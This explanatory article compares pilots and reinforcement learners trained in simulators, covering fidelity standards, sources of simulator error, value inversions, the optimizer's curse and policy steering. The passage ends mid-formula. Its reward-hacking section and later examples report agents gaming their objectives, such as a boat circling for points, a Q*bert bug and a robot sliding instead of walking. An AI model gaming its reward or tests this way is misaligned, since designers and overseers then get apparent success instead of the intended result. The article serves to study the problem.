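# Why optimizing learners exploit simulator errors that human trainees ignore

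## Training in simulators: pilots and reinforcement learners

A simulator is a machine or program that imitates how a real system responds to actions. Airline pilots train in simulators, and robots learn to walk, grasp and fly in them through reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error to get a higher numerical score. All of these simulators are wrong in places. A common view is that pilots ignore these errors, while a program that maximizes a simulated score finds the errors that raise its score and comes to depend on them.

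A simulator error, or artifact, is any difference between how the simulator responds to an action and how the real system would respond. Fidelity is how closely a simulator matches the real system on a stated measure, over a stated range of conditions. A simulator can match an airliner well in cruise and badly in a stall, or combine an exact cockpit with a crude sense of motion. European rules that apply from April 30, 2028 account for this variation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will describe each device by its features and a fidelity level for each, instead of giving the whole device a fixed type and level as the older system did, according to EASA's *Flight Simulation Training Devices (FSTD)*.

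### The full flight simulator

The full flight simulator, a closed cockpit on a moving platform, is the most complete training device in civil aviation. US rules grade these simulators from Level A up to Level D, and the Federal Aviation Administration's *14 CFR Part 60* (2016) sets out part by part what each level must contain.

The simulator's cockpit copies one particular airplane. Controls, instruments and circuit breakers are in the same places as in the real one, every switch moves in the same direction as its counterpart, and the seat puts the pilot's eyes where the airplane's designers intended. Details that training doesn't need are copied less fully. A fire axe, for example, may appear only in silhouette.

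The flight model, the software behind the panel, computes how the airplane moves. It has to account for thrust, drag, altitude, temperature, weight and balance, and at Levels C and D also for fuel sloshing in the tanks. At touchdown, a ground model adds the compression of the landing gear and the friction of the tires. The controls push back against the pilot's hands, and at the higher levels engineers check that feel against measurements from the airplane.

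Motion is harder to copy. A Level C or D platform pitches, rolls and yaws, and also moves up and down, sideways, and forward and back. It can travel only a short distance, so it cannot keep accelerating as an airplane does on a runway. Instead, it surges forward briefly and then tilts nose-up, so that gravity presses the pilot back into the seat. The tilt adds rotations that the airplane never makes. Under the current rules, in eCFR's *Part 60—Flight Simulation Training Device Initial and Continuing Qualification and Use*, builders should keep those rotations small but are not expected to eliminate them. A display outside the windows shows the runway and terrain.

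The instructor works from a separate station inside the simulator, with controls for weather, airport, fuel load and failures. The tasks the rules list for a Level D simulator give a fair picture of a session. The crew starts the engines, taxis and begins a takeoff, during which the instructor fails an engine. The crew climbs out on the remaining engine, flies an approach, breaks it off, comes round again and lands. The instructor can freeze the simulation at any point, move the airplane back to an earlier position and have the crew repeat the approach in a crosswind or with ice on the wings. An instructor who notices a fault in the simulator must log it at the end of the session. The official term is "discrepancy", which the eCFR defines as any aspect of the device "not correct with respect to the aircraft being simulated", including missing parts and faulty paperwork.

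Regulators rely heavily on simulators. For many years US airlines could use them to supplement training in the aircraft but not to replace it entirely. That changed in 1980, when a new appendix to the rules let airlines use simulators for up to 100% of some training, testing and checking, according to the background section of the FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Initial and Continuing Qualification and Use* (2006). A pilot who moves from one airliner type to another can now complete the conversion course without flying the new airplane. The reasons are that simulators let pilots practice emergencies such as engine fires safely, give instructors control over what happens, and cost less to use than the aircraft.

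### Reinforcement learning in a simulator

In reinforcement learning, the trainee is a program, and a numerical reward replaces the instructor's judgment. Suppose the program is learning to make a legged robot walk forward. The simulator first gives it the state, here the position and speed of the robot's body and joints. The program then chooses an action, such as a torque for each motor, using its policy, a rule that maps what it observes to what it does. From the current state and the action, the simulator's transition model computes the robot's state a fraction of a second later. The program receives this new state and a reward, which is calculated with a formula the designer wrote in advance and might be the distance the robot has just moved forward. The cycle then repeats.

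One run of the cycle from start to finish is an episode. A robot's episode ends when it reaches the goal or falls, in the example that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives. The return is the total reward over the episode, often with later rewards discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0.9 and the robot earns a reward of 1 on each of three steps, the return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71.

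The program then updates its policy. In one common family of methods, the policy gives each possible action a probability, and the update shifts those probabilities according to the return that followed. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the simplest case, in which a return of +1 makes the chosen action more likely the next time the same state comes up, and a return of −1 makes it less likely. The simulator then resets the robot to a starting position and another episode begins. A program that changes its policy over many trials in whatever direction raises its return is an optimizing learner.

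A reinforcement learner's update measures how good an action was only by the reward it earned in the simulator. If the simulated floor grips a robot's feet more firmly than a real floor would, then for the same reward, the update reinforces steps that rely on the extra grip as strongly as steps that would also work on a real floor.

This kind of trial and error works badly on real machines, because early policies are close to random and the robot falls constantly. According to *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025), learning mostly stays in simulators because real-world data are scarce and harmful actions can have unacceptable consequences. Hardware is also expensive, and people have to stand by to pick the robot up. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) notes that current simulators can run thousands of robots at once, faster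 than real time, and can repeat an experiment exactly, which no physical laboratory can do.

Training in simulation often works well. Policies for small racing drones that learned largely in simulation have beaten human champions on real courses. Other policies do much worse on the real machine than they did in training. This difference in performance between simulation and the real system, whatever its cause, is called the reality gap, although Aljalbout and colleagues call it the "performance gap" and use "reality gap" for the mismatch between the simulated and real environments.

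### Where simulator errors come from

A simulator has some error from the start because it approximates physics to keep computing time reasonable. Contact between solid objects is a well-known example. Real materials deform under pressure, and friction changes with speed, so a foot or fingertip can stick, slip and let go within a moment. For speed, most simulators treat bodies as perfectly rigid and reduce a contact to a few points with a simplified law of friction. This can produce forces that no real object would exert. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of robot hands, adds that the simulated surfaces are simplified meshes, so the location of the contact may also be slightly off.

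Airflow is no easier to simulate. Turbulence is chaotic, so tiny initial differences grow into large ones, and no simplified model captures it fully. In flight simulators, the problem is concentrated around the stall, where the wing loses lift and the airplane may roll without any command from the pilot. A model suitable for full stall training has to reproduce even the apparent randomness of that behavior, and the FAA requires the operator to declare any stall maneuvers for which the model has known limitations.

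Simulators also approximate continuous motion by dividing time into short steps and computing each state from the one before. If the program holds a falling ball's speed constant during each step, the simulated ball stays slightly above the real one. Shorter steps reduce the error but require more computation. Small errors of this kind can add up over a long task.

A simulator with the right equations will still be inaccurate if their parameters are wrong. Friction, mass and aerodynamic coefficients are hard to measure, and they drift as parts wear, motors warm up and batteries run down. Aircraft makers have far more data than most robot builders, but still not enough. The eCFR text justifies its test tolerances on the ground that modeling and reference data "are often inexact". For a new type of airplane, it allows a simulator to be used for up to two years based on predicted data and a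 limited set of flight tests.

Robot simulators tend to respond too quickly because most assume that a motor produces the commanded force at once, while real motors, gears and electronics lag. Flight simulators, by contrast, tend to respond too slowly because their computers and platform add delay to the airplane's natural response. The FAA allows Level C and D simulators 100 milliseconds of extra delay for motion and instruments and 120 for the view outside.

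Simulators also contain ordinary software bugs. *PHYFU* (Xiao, Liu and Wang, 2023) tested four physics engines, the programs that compute motion and contact inside a simulator, including Google's Brax and NVIDIA's Warp. One check looked for cases where an engine brought two different starting states to the same final state under the same forces, which is impossible in simple frictionless systems. Another checked the gradients, values that some engines supply to speed up learning. About 20 days of testing found 5,932 inputs that gave wrong results. One bug can account for many inputs, so the number of separate faults is surely much smaller. It is more worrying that the engines did not crash on these inputs, because that makes the errors easy to miss.

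Video games show similar failures. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems*, collected 500 clips of them and sorted them into 17 categories. Violations of gravity, such as a police car hanging above a street, were the most common. Players had posted most of the clips because they noticed the failure, so the collection probably underrepresents subtle errors.

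Better engineering reduces all of these errors but doesn't eliminate any of them. Aljalbout and colleagues write that "there are no perfect simulators", but add that a robot does not need one, because a policy can succeed in the real world if it is robust to the differences between the simulator and reality. The errors that matter are the ones a trainee's behavior depends on.

### The claim about pilots and learners

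Set out in steps, the common view is an argument with four premises.

1. Simulators contain errors.
2. Pilots mostly do not build their technique on those errors.
3. An optimizing learner does build its policy on an error whenever the error raises its return and the learner can find it.
4. Regulators wrote the fidelity standards for flight simulators with human trainees in mind.

Passing those standards therefore does not limit the risk that an optimizing learner will develop a policy that scores well in the simulator but does badly, perhaps dangerously, in the real system.

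The premise that simulators contain errors is close to settled, though the size and location of those errors remain open in any given case. The premise that pilots mostly ignore them is a claim about human behavior and needs evidence from training. The word "mostly" matters because, if pilots also pick up habits from a simulator's faults, they differ from reinforcement learners only in degree.

A learner can exploit a simulator error only if some trial reaches the error and the error raises the return, because otherwise the update has nothing to reinforce. When both conditions hold, the risk is model exploitation, in which optimization picks a policy that scores higher than another in simulation but performs worse in reality. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can do very well in simulation "simply by abusing modeling inaccuracies".

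The standards' stated scope is the training and checking of flight crews, and some of their provisions make sense only for a human trainee. For instance, the eCFR text permits certain airport scenes with known inaccuracies if the instructor uses them only under conditions, such as poor visibility, that keep the crew from recognizing the inaccuracies. Poor visibility would not hide them from a program that reads the simulator's state directly.

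Even so, the purpose of the standards is not enough to support the conclusion, because a test that regulators designed for pilots might also catch the errors an optimizer would use. That depends on what the fidelity tests measure and on how much of the learner's behavior stays inside the validation envelope, the range of flight angles over which a flight model is graded according to the data supporting it.

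## What counts as exploiting a simulator error

Suppose a team trains two walking policies for the same robot and tests both in a simulator and on the real machine. Policy A scores 80 in the simulator and 78 in reality. Policy B scores 95 in the simulator but only 20 in reality, because its gait depends on a simulated floor that grips too well. If the team chose by simulator score alone, it would deploy B, which scores 58 points lower than A in reality.

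Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, turned this kind of reversal into a definition. They compare two transition models, T and T′, for a single task, so the states, actions, starting conditions, reward and discount factor are the same under both. J_T(π) is the value of policy π under T, meaning its expected return. The two models are exploitable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains some pair π and π′ with

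J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

The paper calls such a reversal a value inversion. In the example, T is reality, T′ is the simulator, A is π and B is π′.

Only the order of the policies matters here. A second simulator might overstate every policy by 10 points:

| Policy | Real score | First simulator | Second simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78 | 80 | 88 |
| B | 20 | 95 | 30 |

The second simulator has a larger error about A than the first, but it still ranks the policies correctly, so there is nothing to exploit.

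An inversion occurs when the worse policy's error exceeds the better policy's by more than the real gap between them. The first simulator scores B 75 points too high and A 2 points too high. The difference of 73 is larger than the real gap of 58, so B comes out 15 points ahead. In *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, Ariq and Ahmad (2026) show that the error in the gap between two policies equals the difference between their separate errors, so any error they share cancels. They tested 45 policies on each of two tasks, a running cheetah and a walking figure, using a physics engine as reality and a neural network trained on its data as the simulator. For policies from the same training run, the error in the gap was about 11% of the two separate errors combined for the walking task, but 67% for the running task.

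Studies with real robots have also found large simulator errors that leave the ranking of policies intact. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) used a video-generating model as the simulator. Success rates were lower in simulation than on the real robots, but the simulator ranked eight policies accurately. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (Nishizawa, Ohkawa and colleagues, 2026) compared two policies in each of nine combinations of scene and task. The simulated success rates differed from the real ones by 31 percentage points on average, but the better policy also scored higher in simulation in eight of the nine combinations.

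In the ninth, a task with a cup, the measured rankings were reversed. The two policies succeeded 40% and 35% of the time in reality, but 37.5% and 73.75% in simulation. Each policy had only 20 real trials, so the real difference is eight successes against seven, which could easily be chance. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) handles such cases with a metric called mean maximum rank violation, which weights each wrong ranking by the real gap between the policies. The cup task scores 0.05 on this metric. Policies A and B would score 0.58 if their scores were success percentages.

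### Why inversions are hard to avoid

The main theorem of Bhamidipaty and colleagues shows that inversions are close to unavoidable once a learner can choose among enough policies. In their setting, a policy is a list of probabilities, one for each action in each state. The theorem applies to any policy set that contains an open subset. Roughly, this means that the set includes some policy along with every policy whose probabilities are only slightly different.

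On such a set, two transition models are exploitable unless at least one is trivial or the two are equivalent. A trivial model gives every policy the same value, which leaves no ranking to reverse. Equivalent models rank all the policies identically, as reality and the simulator that adds 10 points to everything do. If neither reality nor the simulator is trivial, the simulator either ranks the whole set correctly or gets at least one pair wrong, so making it more accurate does not remove the inversions unless the ranking becomes perfect.

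The proof uses the gradient at a policy, which is the direction of change that raises the policy's value fastest. Suppose a policy has two adjustable probabilities. In the simulator, value rises at a rate of 3 with the first probability and 1 with the second. In reality, the rates are 1 and 3. Raising either probability therefore helps both in the simulator and in reality. But if a learner raises the first by 0.01 and lowers the second by 0.01, the simulated value rises by about 0.02 and the real value falls by about 0.02. The policies before and after this change form an inverted pair.

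A change of this kind exists wherever the two gradients point in even slightly different directions. To rule it out, the gradients would have to line up at every policy in the open subset. A policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its probabilities, and the behavior of such a function in one small region determines its behavior everywhere. Therefore, if the gradients line up throughout the subset, the two models rank all policies identically, which is the exception for equivalent models.

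Inversions can occur even among policies that a competent learner might settle on, because the theorem also holds for the set of all policies within a fixed margin of the best value, however small the margin, and for the set of nearly deterministic policies. How worrying this is depends on whether the margin is measured in real or simulated value. If every policy in the set is within 5 points of the best real value, choosing the wrong one loses at most 5 points. The loss has no such limit if the policies are only known to be within 5 points of the best simulated value, and B could be one of them.

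### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, whereas a robot's joint angles and motor torques vary continuously. The paper leaves that extension to future work. The theorem also doesn't cover a short list of finished policies, because such a list contains no open subset. The paper gives an example of three policies that every possible simulator ranks correctly. One policy earns the reward at every step in both states, another never earns it, and the third earns it in only one of the two states, so it always ranks between the others.

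The theorem may not apply as stated to neural networks. In a large environment, a network has far fewer adjustable weights than there are probabilities to set, so it cannot adjust each probability independently. The argument about gradients still applies, because any small change in the weights that raises the simulated value and lowers the real one produces an inverted pair.

An inversion may also be tiny. A relaxed definition, ε-exploitation, therefore counts only pairs that the two models rank in opposite orders by more than a chosen amount ε, and it can be used to derive a planning horizon within which such inversions cannot occur. In a three-state environment where no policy's return can exceed 10, the largest ε at which an inversion remained was 0.66 for one simulator and 4.35 for another, even though the second simulator's transition probabilities were closer to the true ones as measured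 by worst-case error.

Finally, a learner may not find an inversion even if one exists. "Exploitable" describes a pair of models, whereas exploitation also requires that optimization pick the wrong policy. In the simulator with the 0.66 inversion, for example, policies differ only in the probability of choosing the action that tends to lead toward the reward. As this probability increases from 0 to 1, the real value rises throughout, but the simulated value falls until about 0.3 and then rises. A learner that starts at 0.5 and changes the probability in small steps to increase the simulated value moves toward 1, the best setting in reality. If it starts at 0.1, it moves to 0, the worst setting.

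Ariq and Ahmad looked for this by giving ten policies per task 500 further training steps inside the learned simulator. They found inversion rates of 30% for the cheetah and 20% for the walker. Real returns fell by an average of 22 and 29 points. Simulated returns fell by only about 5 and 17 points, so they understated the damage, but the learners had not, on average, gained from the simulator's errors. One cheetah policy's real return dropped from 329 to 150 while its simulated return rose by about 1.

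A clearer case of exploitation comes from *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026). The researchers trained policies for the ANYmal D robot in simulators that had learned from recordings of walking without falls. The policies fell in at most 0.2% of episodes in these simulators, but in all 80 episodes in a physics simulation. *The Open Ant* (2026), which presents a robot for reinforcement learning research, reports a probable case on hardware. In early experiments, policies earned high simulated rewards by rapidly jittering the robot's feet, which the physical robot could not reproduce. An ordinary gait would presumably have scored lower in simulation and higher on the robot.

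A simulator can rank finished policies well and still be unsafe to train in. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) treats exploitation by a policy that trains or searches inside the simulator as the most stringent test of reliability, but says a simulator that fails this test may still be useful for ranking policies over short horizons.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking also produces a high score and a bad result, but the error is in the reward rather than the simulator. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the definition on which Bhamidipaty and colleagues modeled theirs. Two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders while the physics stays the same. In the paper's example, the owner of a cleaning robot values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each but rewards the robot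 only for the attic. The robot earns 1 for cleaning only the attic and nothing for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, although the owner would value the latter at 2. A perfect simulation of the house would not fix this, because the reward would still rank the two policies in the wrong order.

To calculate a policy's value, one multiplies the reward for each combination of state and action by how often the policy reaches it, discounting later visits, and adds up the results. A wrong reward function assigns the wrong reward to a visit, while a wrong transition model gets the number of visits wrong. Running the policy on the real system and scoring it with the same reward formula shows which has happened. The cleaning robot still earns its 1 for the attic, which points to the reward function, while Policy B falls from 95 to 20, which points to the transition model.

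*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a boat in the racing game Coast Runners that was rewarded for hitting green blocks along the course. The boat learned to go in circles hitting the same blocks instead of finishing the race. This behavior did not depend on an error in the game's physics, so the boat would keep its score if such errors were fixed.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that any case of exploitation can be recast as one of reward hacking, so the two are mathematically closer than these examples suggest. They take the inverted pair A and B and count how often each one reaches each combination of state and action under the real physics. They then define a new reward that is positive for combinations B reaches more often than A and negative for those it reaches less often. B always beats A under this reward, so the new reward and the original rank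 the pair in opposite orders. The construction is artificial, however, because nobody would have written that reward, and one can build it only after finding the inverted pair.

The converse is false. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each press of a left button and another gives 1 for each press of a right button, regardless of what else happens. Switching between these rewards reverses the ranking of a policy that always presses left and one that always presses right, so the rewards are hackable. No change to the physics could reverse that ranking under either reward, because each reward depends only on which button is pressed.

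Both definitions are strict. Skalse and colleagues call theirs "arguably too strict", partly because it counts behavior that is excellent by the true reward but poor by the stated one, which a learner is unlikely to come across. They add that hackability by no means guarantees hacking. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, also find the definition too restrictive, and argue that a good one should count behavior as hacking only if its true reward falls below a threshold. The same objection applies to exploitation. If two policies score 80 and 81 in the simulator but 78 and 77 in reality, their ranking is inverted, but few people would call the result a failure.

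Krakovna and colleagues do not separate physics errors from reward errors. They count exploiting simulator bugs as specification gaming, which is behavior that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome, because they treat the training environment as part of the task specification. In one of their examples, a simulated robot that should have learned to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. This broader category is useful for judging whether designers got what they wanted. The narrower one is more useful for training in simulators because physics and reward errors need different repairs. More accurate contact physics might stop the robot from sliding, but it would not stop the boat from circling.

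### Plain transfer failure

A policy can also fail in reality without having gained anything from the simulator's errors. Suppose a policy scores 80 in simulation and 30 in reality because the real camera lags, and every alternative scores lower in both. The reality gap is 50 points, but choosing by simulated score still selects the best policy. *Physical AI* (2026), which sorts reality gaps by their source, gives a correct plan carried out at the wrong place or time as the typical symptom of a gap in what the robot observes. Such an error lowers the robot's score in reality without necessarily having raised it in simulation.

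A failed test on the real machine does not show whether a design exploited a simulator error. In *RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026), AI coding agents designed small robots to cross obstacles, using a stock of standard parts. Fifteen designs passed in the first simulator, which relied on public data about the parts, but none crossed the real course in 44 tries. Some of the simulator's numbers were badly wrong. For instance, it assumed that a friction pin held 24.5 newton-millimeters, when the real pin held 4.5. With a better simulator, most designs that passed also worked in reality. Causes of the remaining failures included asymmetric assembly, drivetrains that people had built too tight, and parts that worked loose. These failures can hardly all count as exploitation, since some depend on how a person assembled the robot, which no simulation of the intended design would cover.

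A robot with spoked wheels crossed a set of bumps in simulation, but in reality its wheels spun against a ridge. After receiving video of the failure, the agent lowered the simulated friction between hard plastic and the bumps from 0.39 to 0.30. The simulated robot then failed in the same way, which showed that its original success had depended on the extra grip. Correcting a suspected error and rerunning the same policy is a good test of whether the policy relied on that error.

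An inversion requires a comparison with another policy, so this alone does not establish one. The agent's replacement design did cross the real bumps. If the old simulator would also have passed that design, it would have scored both designs equally, and a tie is not an inversion under the strict definition. Simulators that report only pass or fail will produce many such ties, so the definition works better with graded scores.

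### Three hard cases

In the Atari game Q*bert, a learner found a bug that yields a huge number of points. If the aim is to score points in that game, the game is both the training environment and the real system, so there is only one transition model and no inversion is possible. Krakovna and colleagues note that when researchers use Atari games to benchmark learning algorithms, it does not matter whether the agent wins through a loophole. Exploiting the bug could still be reward hacking if the designers wanted ordinary play and used points as a stand-in for it.

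Whether a bug counts as a simulator error depends on what the program is meant to represent. A bug that lets a car pass through a barrier is part of the physics of a driving game, but it is an error in a simulator for real cars. The version of the game can also matter, because a bug in an emulator may be absent from the original console.

Physical tricks that a learner first finds in simulation raise the opposite problem, because they can look like exploitation when they are not. Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a miniature humanoid in simulation to play one-on-one soccer. It learned to turn by pivoting on the corner of one foot, which the authors say would be challenging to script. Contact between a foot's edge and the floor is just where one would expect a simulator to be wrong. Yet the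 pivot worked on the real robot, at 2.85 radians per second compared with 3.19 in simulation. The scripted turn that came with the robot managed 0.71. The authors don't give the scripted turn's speed in simulation, but it would have to be about four and a half times its real speed to reverse the ranking. The simulator was 12% too generous about a real shortcut. (People do this too: the NASCAR driver Ross Chastain's 2022 wall ride was a video game move that worked on a real track.)

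Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from undesirable to desirable, and say there is no objective way to distinguish between them. A test on the real system settles most of the doubt about physics, but not whether the designer wants the result. In one of their examples, an agent had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward measured the height of the red block's underside, so it flipped the block over, a trick that would also work on a real table.

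The definition is least clear about a policy that uses an error harmlessly. Policy C, for example, might take quicker steps because the simulated floor has extra grip, and score 90 in simulation and 82 in reality. C relies on the error, since correcting the friction would lower its simulated score. But it beats policy A, which scores 80 in simulation and 78 in reality, on both measures, so the two are not inverted. If a policy D has a gait that suits the real floor and scores 85 in simulation and 84 in reality, then C and D are inverted, and choosing C over D gives up 2 points in reality.

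Whether C counts as exploitation therefore depends on which other policies are in the comparison. A large policy set will usually contain a policy like D. Even if C has the best simulated score, some small change will normally raise its real score and lower its simulated one, unless C is also the best in reality. It seems more sensible to ask how much real score is lost through the inversion than whether there is one. A loss of 2 points may not matter, but the 58 points lost by choosing B over A clearly would.

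Comparing rankings also misses the danger of inflated scores. If the best available policy scores 95 in simulation and 20 in reality, and every other policy does worse in both, ranking by simulated score still identifies the best policy, but a team that trusts the 95 will deploy a robot that falls over.

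## Why maximizing a simulated score seeks out errors

The best score in a simulator tends to be too high even if the simulator's errors favor no policy in particular. Suppose ten policies are equally good, and the simulator's score for each is wrong by a random amount that averages zero. The highest of the ten scores will almost always be too high. Choosing among candidates by imperfect scores is enough to cause this, but a reinforcement learner can also seek out errors, because its policy influences which states it reaches. If the simulator gives too much reward in some state, the learner can find a policy that goes there and stays.

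### Selection

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies business decisions in which analysts estimate the value of each option and choose the highest. It shows that, on average, the chosen option is worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average zero. In the paper's simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed (bell-shaped) errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

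The overestimate grows with the number of candidates:

| Equally good policies | Expected overestimate of the winner, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

If the standard deviation of the simulator's errors is 5 points, the best of a million policies will score about 24 points too high. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the overestimate as the size of the errors times a factor that rises with the number of policies, so halving the errors halves the overestimate. The factor rises slowly, increasing by only half when the number of policies goes from a thousand to a million.

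People make the same mistake at auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who overestimated the most. The paper cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the average winning bid was $10.01. It also cites experiments in which groups of six or seven bidders lost money while groups of three or four made a profit.

The table exaggerates what happens in a single training run. Each new policy is a small change from the one before, so neighboring policies share most of their errors. A run that passes through a million policies therefore has far fewer than a million independent chances of a lucky score.

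### The simulation optimization bias

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) derived the same effect for robots in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*. Engineers rarely know a robot's exact masses, friction and delays, so they treat these as random and draw n simulators from a range of plausible ones. Let J(π) be the average return of policy π over the whole range, and Ĵ(π) its average return over the n simulators drawn. For any policy fixed before the draw, Ĵ(π) equals J(π) on average over many such draws, written E[Ĵ(π)] = J(π).

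The learner does not fix a policy in advance. It looks for the one with the highest Ĵ. In every draw, that highest score is at least as high as the score of any particular policy:

max Ĵ ≥ Ĵ(π).

Averaging both sides over all draws gives

E[max Ĵ] ≥ E[Ĵ(π)] = J(π).

This holds for every π, including the policy with the best true value, so

E[max Ĵ] − max J ≥ 0.

The left-hand side is the simulation optimization bias, the expected amount by which the best simulated score exceeds the best real one. The result follows from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of a maximum is never less than the maximum of the averages. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the optimizer's curse from the same inequality and relates it to overfitting in machine learning.

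Suppose a floor is equally likely to be grippy or slippery. A long-stepping gait scores 10 on the grippy floor and 0 on the slippery one, and a short-stepping gait does the reverse, so both have a true average of 5. With one simulator, one of the gaits scores 10 whichever floor is simulated, so the bias is 5. With two simulators, the floors match half the time, and the best average score is again 10. When they differ, both gaits average 5. The expected best score is therefore 7.5, and the bias is 2.5. With 100 simulators, the bias is about 0.4.

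Muratore and colleagues prove that the bias never grows as the number of simulators, n, rises. An average over n + 1 simulators is also the average of n + 1 smaller averages, each leaving out one simulator. Using a single policy for all the smaller averages can't score higher overall than using the best policy for each, so the expected maximum cannot go up. The bias may shrink slowly, though. In their example, a person in a catapult on either Mars or Venus must set the spring to keep the flight as low as possible without knowing which planet it is. The bias is still about 0.9 meters after 30 sampled planets.

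### Inflated scores and bad choices

If all the candidates are equally good, the winner's score is inflated but the choice costs nothing. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which is about choosing among treatments in randomized experiments, therefore separates overestimation from regret, the gap in true value between the best option and the one chosen. The disappointment in Smith and Winkler's sense, the winner's score minus its own true value, is the sum of the two:

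expected disappointment = simulation optimization bias + expected regret.

A table in Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, lets us separate the bias from the regret in a choice among three options. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54, of which about 0.22 is bias and 0.32 is regret. The 2006 paper gave 0.22 as the total disappointment, but that figure appears to be the bias alone. When the true values are three standard deviations apart, the best option has the highest estimate 98% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.07. So selection does little harm when the real differences between policies are large compared with the errors.

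Maximizing a simulated score does more harm when some scores are less reliable than others. In *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations*, Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues (2023) consider boxes with hidden rewards, where the chooser sees one noisy estimate per box and knows how noisy each estimate is. They cite an earlier proof that picking the largest estimate is not the best strategy there. Suppose a robot has one cautious gait, which the simulator scores correctly at 2, and many aggressive gaits, each truly worth 0, whose scores have a standard deviation of 1. At least one aggressive gait outscores the cautious one 21% of the time if there are 10 of them, and 90% of the time if there are 100. Whenever this happens, picking the highest score loses 2 points of real performance. Simulators usually model steady motion well and hard contact or stalled flight poorly, so selection favors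 behavior in the regions they model worst.

The distribution of the errors also matters. If true values and errors are both normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of any policy's lead over the average policy is real, however large the lead, so picking a higher score still helps. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results showing that when extreme errors are more common than extreme true values, the highest scores come mostly from error, and harder optimization stops helping or even lowers the true value. A physics engine that is nearly always accurate but occasionally flings a robot across the room has errors of this kind.

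### When there is only one simulator

The derivation by Muratore and colleagues assumes that simulators are drawn at random from a range and that the real machine's expected performance is the average over that range. Many teams train in a single simulator, whose errors stay the same from run to run and need not average to zero. If its simulated motors are weaker than the real ones, every score may be too low, and the best simulated score may be below the best real one. The inequality therefore doesn't guarantee an overestimate when there is only one simulator.

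A weaker result, however, holds for any simulator. As with the two walking policies earlier, a worse policy can score higher only if the simulator's error favors it by at least the real gap between the two. So whenever the winner in simulation isn't the best policy, the error favors it over the best one by at least as much as the team loses by deploying it. This argument doesn't rely on randomness. *Decision System Engineering* notes that the same is true of auctions, where choosing the highest bid also selects for bias when bidders have different biases.

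Optimizing in simulation loses nothing if the policy that scores highest there is also the best policy in reality. *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (2025) cites results showing that an imperfect simulator can achieve this under specific conditions, but it is not guaranteed. Muratore and colleagues trained policies for two laboratory devices, a plate that balances a ball and a cart that balances a pole, using a single fixed model of each. The policies solved both tasks in simulation. On the hardware, they succeeded in only 2 of the trials with the ball and none with the pole. The experiment did not test whether the policies gained from particular simulator errors, so some of the failures may simply reflect a lack of robustness.

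### Steering

So far, we have treated the error in each policy's score as a single number. That error comes from particular states and actions, and the policy determines how often it visits them.

Suppose a drone simulator has an error that awards 5 extra points for every time step spent in a patch of air beside a wall. Ordinary flying passes through the patch once in 10,000 steps, so the error adds half a point on average to an episode of 1,000 steps. A policy that hovers in the patch for the whole episode gains 5,000 extra points, which is 10,000 times as much.

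An engineer who checked this simulator against recordings of ordinary flights would find an average error of 0.0005 points per step and might well approve it. But that average is correct only for policies that fly like the ones in the recordings. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) similarly points out that a learned simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition that a policy can learn to visit repeatedly. The paper also proves that finding the policy a simulator misjudges most is itself a reinforcement learning problem.

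*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* measured how far policies strayed from the simulator's training data. The policies that always fell in the physics test had reached states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from that data as the original developers' policy had. A policy trained in the developers' released simulator strayed 1.9 times as far and fell in only 10% of physics episodes. The failing policies still earned higher returns in their own simulators, between 3.79 and 5.13, compared with 2.07 for the policy trained in the released simulator.

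### How the update reinforces an error

Nothing in the standard learning rule counteracts this. In the simplest policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, the program runs an episode and then changes the policy's adjustable weights θ by an amount proportional to

Σ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ).

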